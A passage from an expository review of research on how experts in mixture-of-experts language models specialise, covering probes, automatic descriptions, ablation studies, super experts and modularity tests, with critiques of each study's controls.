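In the models with experts, a probe that read a single neuron often scored close to the maximum, while probes of dense models usually needed several neurons to do so. Scores were higher in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates 25%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing encourages neurons to represent single concepts.

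The comparison may favour models with experts, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and they don't mention rebalancing the examples and non-examples afterwards. If 95% of an expert's tokens are verbs, a probe that labels every token a verb has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97, even if no neuron responds to verbs. They also kept the best result from any expert in any layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million expert neurons to choose from, compared with about 350,000 in the dense Qwen3-4B. The link with sparsity is based on six models that differ in many other ways.

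### Automatic descriptions of experts

Herbst and colleagues next had a language model describe whole experts. They included every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and another model, ERNIE-4.5. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the models and, for each expert, collected the 32-token snippets in which it made its largest single contributions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of an expert's snippets, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and wrote a one-sentence description. A separate copy of Gemini then read the description and 20 new snippets, ten from the same expert and ten from other experts in its layer, and judged which snippets fitted the description.

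Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. A scorer that accepted every snippet would get 0.67, so the descriptions carry information. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes the jargon of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 deals with the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute are incomplete. In their view, experts perform fine-grained tasks, which may lie within a subject but don't cover all of it.

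However, the descriptions are based on extreme cases. OLMoE's average expert is selected for about 250,000 of 2 million tokens, but Gemini was shown only 20 snippets, chosen for their peaks. The expert may do something quite different on the rest of its tokens. The new snippets can't reveal this, because Herbst and colleagues chose them in the same way.

The tests can reveal a description that is too narrow. Gemini described one expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, apparently because words such as "defeat" and "prevail" stood out, but most of the snippets involved ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The scorer accepted only one of the expert's ten new snippets and none of the other experts', which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. This is the same kind of mistake as calling an expert for grainy textures a deer expert, but here the test detected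 it.

### A specialisation score without human labels

To avoid human categories, Herbst and colleagues let the model's own vocabulary define the groups. A language model stores an output vector for every token, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar vectors. The researchers sorted these vectors into clusters, from 10 large ones to 5,000 small ones. If P(c) is the share of an expert's tokens in cluster c, and Q(c) is the average share over all experts in the layer, the expert's score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

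S = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) log₂ [P(c) / M(c)]

The score is 0 if the expert's mix of tokens matches the layer's average and 1 if they have no clusters in common. Suppose there are two clusters, the layer's average is an even split, and one expert gets 90% of its tokens from the first cluster. M is then 0.7 and 0.3, and the score is about 0.15.

Like mutual information, this score is above 0 by chance in any finite sample. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average, and subtract its expected score. This correction matters most for experts that rarely win and for fine clusters, which may contain only a few tokens.

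They calculate the score twice. The routing score uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and the functional score uses the tokens whose scores the expert's output raises. The table gives both for three OLMoE experts, named after what they seem to do.

| Expert | Routing score, 10 clusters | Routing score, 5,000 clusters | Functional score, 10 clusters | Functional score, 5,000 clusters |
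|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a nearly average mix of tokens but raises the scores of a small, unusual set, so its role can't be identified from a log of its inputs. The name expert shows the opposite pattern, with an unusual mix of inputs but a nearly average mix of tokens whose scores it raises. In OLMoE's late layers, functional scores were generally much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as strong support for the view that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

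Some of this increase is automatic, because splitting a cluster into smaller ones can never lower the divergence. Still, a rise from 0.049 to 0.349 is large enough to suggest that the bracket expert's output is narrow. But the role-playing expert shows the same pattern, and it handles a small subject, so the score can't distinguish an expert that performs an operation from one that covers a narrow subject. Low scores with ten clusters are also weak evidence against broad subjects, because the coarse clusters don't correspond to subjects. One of them contains word stems such as "analys" and "correl".

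### Trigger words and target words

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether an expert's description predicts its effect on the output. They picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 test sentences for each expert from its description alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, whose score the expert should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

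They measured the effect by direct logit attribution. Each layer of the model adds to a running vector, and the model scores a word by comparing the final vector with that word's output vector. The score is therefore a sum with one term for each part of the model, apart from a rescaling step that the method approximates. An expert's term is its contribution to the target word's score.

In most cases, the chosen expert was either the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Only eight experts contribute anything for each token, so being in the top eight means little more than that the router picked the expert and it contributed in the right direction. On control sentences, written for other experts in the layer, the router left it out 80% of the time. The router leaves out an average OLMoE expert on 87.5% of tokens, so if Herbst and colleagues checked the router only at the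 trigger word, the control result is about what chance would produce. The matched sentences are the real evidence, because the router would pick an average expert on only 12.5% of them.

Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but the method splits up the output of an intact model without switching anything off. Suppose an expert adds 3 to the score of "room", and the ninth-ranked expert would have added 2.5 in its place. The method assigns the first expert an effect of 3, although the score would fall by only 0.5 without it. The method also measures only the expert's direct effect, not its effect through later layers. It therefore provides weaker causal evidence than ablation, but it supports the descriptions because the test sentences were new.

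### Removing and forcing single experts

Removing an expert may barely change a model's predictions even if that expert wins mainly on one kind of task. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen and colleagues found an expert that won on 66.9% of tokens in programming tasks and almost never in other tasks, while the average expert wins on about 6%. Other experts were similarly selective for mathematics. The researchers took the experts that won most often on mathematics in each layer, removed them one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed on 1,000 mathematics problems. Most removals had almost no effect, but three had clearly larger effects, and removing an expert in layer 9 had by far the largest.

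They also did the opposite, forcing the model to use an expert whether or not the router had picked it. On 24 mathematics problems that the model had got wrong, forcing the layer 9 expert produced five correct answers. Only experts whose removal had a large effect brought meaningful gains when forced. Trying again would also solve some of these problems, but that benefit should have been about the same whichever expert was forced. Because five was the best result among many candidates, a repeat would probably produce fewer correct answers.

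This is good evidence that a few frequently used experts matter far more than the rest. But Chen and colleagues measured the effect of removal only on mathematics. The layer 9 expert might matter just as much for poetry, so the result is not evidence that its role is specific to mathematics.

Forcing the model to use chosen experts helped most when the router had nearly selected them. When Chen and colleagues always substituted the chosen experts for the lowest-ranked ones the router had selected, accuracy fell on two of three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose on all three when they substituted an expert only if the router had ranked it in its top 16. An expert that is useful on some tokens can apparently do harm on others.

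At most steps, the model can do without some of the winning experts. Chen and colleagues cut the number of winners in DeepSeek-V2-Lite from six to five, and its accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, stayed at 71.67%. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PCoMoE*, tried the same reduction in one layer at a time and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. The loss was very small in some layers and large in others, and the losses compounded when several layers each had one winner fewer. Chen and colleagues may have seen no loss because Winogrande accuracy changes only when an answer flips, whereas a prediction test measures small changes at every token. Both studies drop whichever expert ranks last on the current token, so neither can show what any particular expert does.

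A language model also has many more substitutes for a missing module than a small agent does. When a Meta-RIMs module drops out, only two idle modules could replace it. A layer of Qwen3 has 120 idle experts for every token, and dozens of later layers can compensate for the loss. Engmann and colleagues argue that this explains why so many methods of choosing experts to remove seem to work. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, nearly any choice is harmless on average, so a method can succeed without identifying which experts matter.

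The experts are only partly redundant. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranked all the experts in a language model by their contribution to arithmetic. Removing 70 of them, about 27% of the total, lowered accuracy by only 14%, but removing the top 40 contributors reduced it to zero.

### Super experts

Losing a few particular experts can cripple a model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three such "super experts" among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing all three lowered the model's average score on nine benchmarks from 70.22 to 55.00, while removing random experts instead gave an average of 70.36 over five runs. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, removing ten of 15,677 experts lowered the average on five difficult benchmarks from 75.64 to 1.81, and removing random experts again had almost no effect.

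Su and colleagues also found that, on certain tokens, a super expert produces a few output values far larger than normal. Later layers carry these values forward, and the values create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. When the researchers removed the super experts, the huge values disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed.

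A super expert therefore has a job that people can describe and that hardly any other expert does, which is close to the definition of a role. But the job isn't tied to a subject, since Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether they used web text, mathematics, code or Chinese exam questions. Removing Qwen3's super experts reduced accuracy most on a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.61% to 42.38%. On an easy science test, accuracy fell only from 79.50% to 76.05%. Someone who tested just these two subjects could mistake the super experts for mathematics experts.

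Super experts can also distort other removal studies. A random control group will nearly always miss three super experts among 6,144 experts, but a group chosen for some other reason may include one. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the least-used experts can also remove super experts. As a control, it spares the super experts and removes the same number of others. Any study of a large group of experts could use the same control.

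### The standing committee

Wang and colleagues call the few experts that receive much of the routing weight in every subject a "standing committee". Judging by the log of winners, these experts seem to handle the structure of a text. Words such as "the" and "in" went to the same committee members across subjects, as did words that set up a question, such as "which" and "suppose". Technical terms from chemistry or finance went to many different experts. If this is right, each side of the dispute describes part of the model, because a core of experts handles common tokens and syntax while the experts outside it handle subjects.

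However, committee membership depends partly on the number of winners. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMoE with six winners instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four, only 17% did.

When Wang and colleagues masked the committee in layer 2, 10 or 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, respectively. Super experts can't explain the drops for layers 10 and 26, because Su and colleagues found this model's two super experts in layers 3 and 4. But the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Of the answers it still gave with the layer 26 committee masked, about 5% were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A result that far below chance suggests general damage that left the model unable to produce sensible output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge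 that they didn't test the effect of masking random experts or other experts used about as often as the committee.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports a test with many of the missing controls. Each layer of Cohere's open-weight model Command A+ has 128 competing experts, of which the router selects eight, plus a shared expert. For each of three languages and three skills, the researchers picked the 16 experts that the router favoured most on that kind of text. They fixed these six families and their predicted roles before removing any experts.

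They then blocked one family at a time and let other experts take its place. To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. First, blocking it had to raise the loss on its own kind of text by more than two standard deviations above the average rise from blocking 16 random experts. Second, the loss on any other language (for the language families) or skill (for the skill families) could rise by no more than a third as much. The table gives the increases in loss, in nats.

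| Family | Own text | Threshold from random experts | Worst-hit other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Every family except general reasoning beat the random experts, so most families matter for their own text. The Arabic, Spanish and mathematics families also passed the second test, though Spanish only barely did. Only Arabic still passed after Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Blocking the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, which is like going from choosing among about eight equally likely tokens to choosing among 49.

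The result for mathematics depended on the measure. When the researchers counted correct answers instead of measuring loss, blocking the mathematics family lowered the score by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, so the effect wasn't selective. But the mathematics test had only 25 problems, and 16 points is four problems. Blocking the code family made code harder to predict but didn't change how many of the 60 programming tasks the model solved.

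Arabic has its own script, and its tokens rarely appear in other text. Dividing the text by token would therefore also produce an Arabic module, the clearest in the study. Mathematics, code and general reasoning share vocabulary and methods, which may be why their experts are harder to separate.

The choice of families may have made the test too strict. From the paper's description, a family seems to be a list of 16 expert numbers that the researchers blocked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next, so such a family would mix specialists with other experts that happen to share their numbers. A family chosen separately in each layer might be more selective. Arabic's success is therefore stronger evidence for a distinct role than the failures are against one.

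Salomone and colleagues also blocked up to 32 of the experts that different kinds of text shared most. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell gradually, and by only about 11 points, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a collapse after masking a handful of experts in one layer. The results probably differ because Command A+ could replace the blocked experts with its next-ranked ones, while Wang and colleagues describe rescaling the weights of the remaining experts, which lets experts the router had ranked low determine the output. The models and the choice of experts also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

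### Experts behind single facts

Language models often answer a factual question correctly in one language but not in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used this to find experts involved in recalling particular facts, a much narrower target than subjects. They asked two models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts with higher router weights in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the language itself, and about 5% of experts that had high weights on many questions.

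This left an average of about 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues blocked them all, let other experts replace them, and asked the question again.

| Experts blocked | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
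| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row matters most because it shows that the damage was specific to the question. Experts found for one question did little harm to another. Over hundreds of questions, this amounts to a large set of double dissociations, which is some of the best evidence that small groups of experts do distinct work.

Both comparison rows are somewhat too easy to beat, though. The experts found for a question had high router weights on that question, while a random expert in these models is selected for only about 6% of tokens. Blocking heavily used experts will usually disturb an answer more than blocking rarely used ones, whatever their roles. A stricter control would block experts that were used equally often when the model answered correctly and when it failed.

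Blocking also left more than half of the correct answers unchanged. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 69 of 381 questions became unanswerable in every language. Bandarkar and colleagues think that the models often reached the answer by another route. As evidence, they cite that blocking turned 3.9% of GLM-4.5-Air's wrong answers into correct ones, while about 2% of answers change from run to run anyway. Blocking worked less well when a model had known the fact in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because the model has more routes to well-known facts.

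Nudging the router towards these experts didn't help in the languages where the model failed. So the experts seem to be necessary for many of the answers but not sufficient. They may depend on information from earlier layers that is missing in those languages. It is unclear whether they store the fact or carry out a step in retrieving it.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Researchers may also be looking at units that are too large. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual neurons in six models by how much they added to the layer's output on each kind of text, and selected the top 6.25% in every layer. Two separate samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected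 by chance.

Most of the experts that hold these neurons contain a mix of neurons specialised in different domains. Suppose 40% of an expert's specialised neurons belong to mathematics, compared with 10% across the whole layer. The expert has four times the expected share of mathematics neurons, and the router tends to select it more often for mathematical text, but 60% of its specialised neurons still belong to other domains. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of mixture to reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since it shows that experts can partly specialise in a subject without any clear boundary between subjects.

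Most of the difference between domains remained when Zhou and colleagues considered only tokens that appear in all domains, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference. Format also had a large effect. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text with the same content shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, which is another reason to be cautious about a standing committee found with multiple-choice questions.

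Ternovtsii and Bilak went furthest in shrinking the experts. Each expert reads a single direction in the input and writes a single direction in the output, so it is roughly the size of one neuron. Even so, only about 15% were clear specialists, judged by the words they promote, and 65% were a moderate mixture. In a further test, the researchers rewrote the output of one expert for place names. The probability of such words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and didn't change on others.

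### Roles that training puts in place

Designers can also assign a role instead of waiting for one to emerge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds new experts to existing models and moves hazardous knowledge into them so that it can be removed later. In one version of Qwen3.5, removing the added experts cut the score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

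The paper reports that in one setting, at an earlier stage of training, removing the added experts lowered the score on the hazardous test by 15.1 points. As a control, removing the same number of original experts, chosen in one random draw, raised the score by 0.7 points. The separation was less complete after further training, when the biology score without the added experts was 42.8%. Even so, the division is much cleaner than Salomone and colleagues found for any skill in Command A+, whose experts were not trained to keep skills apart.
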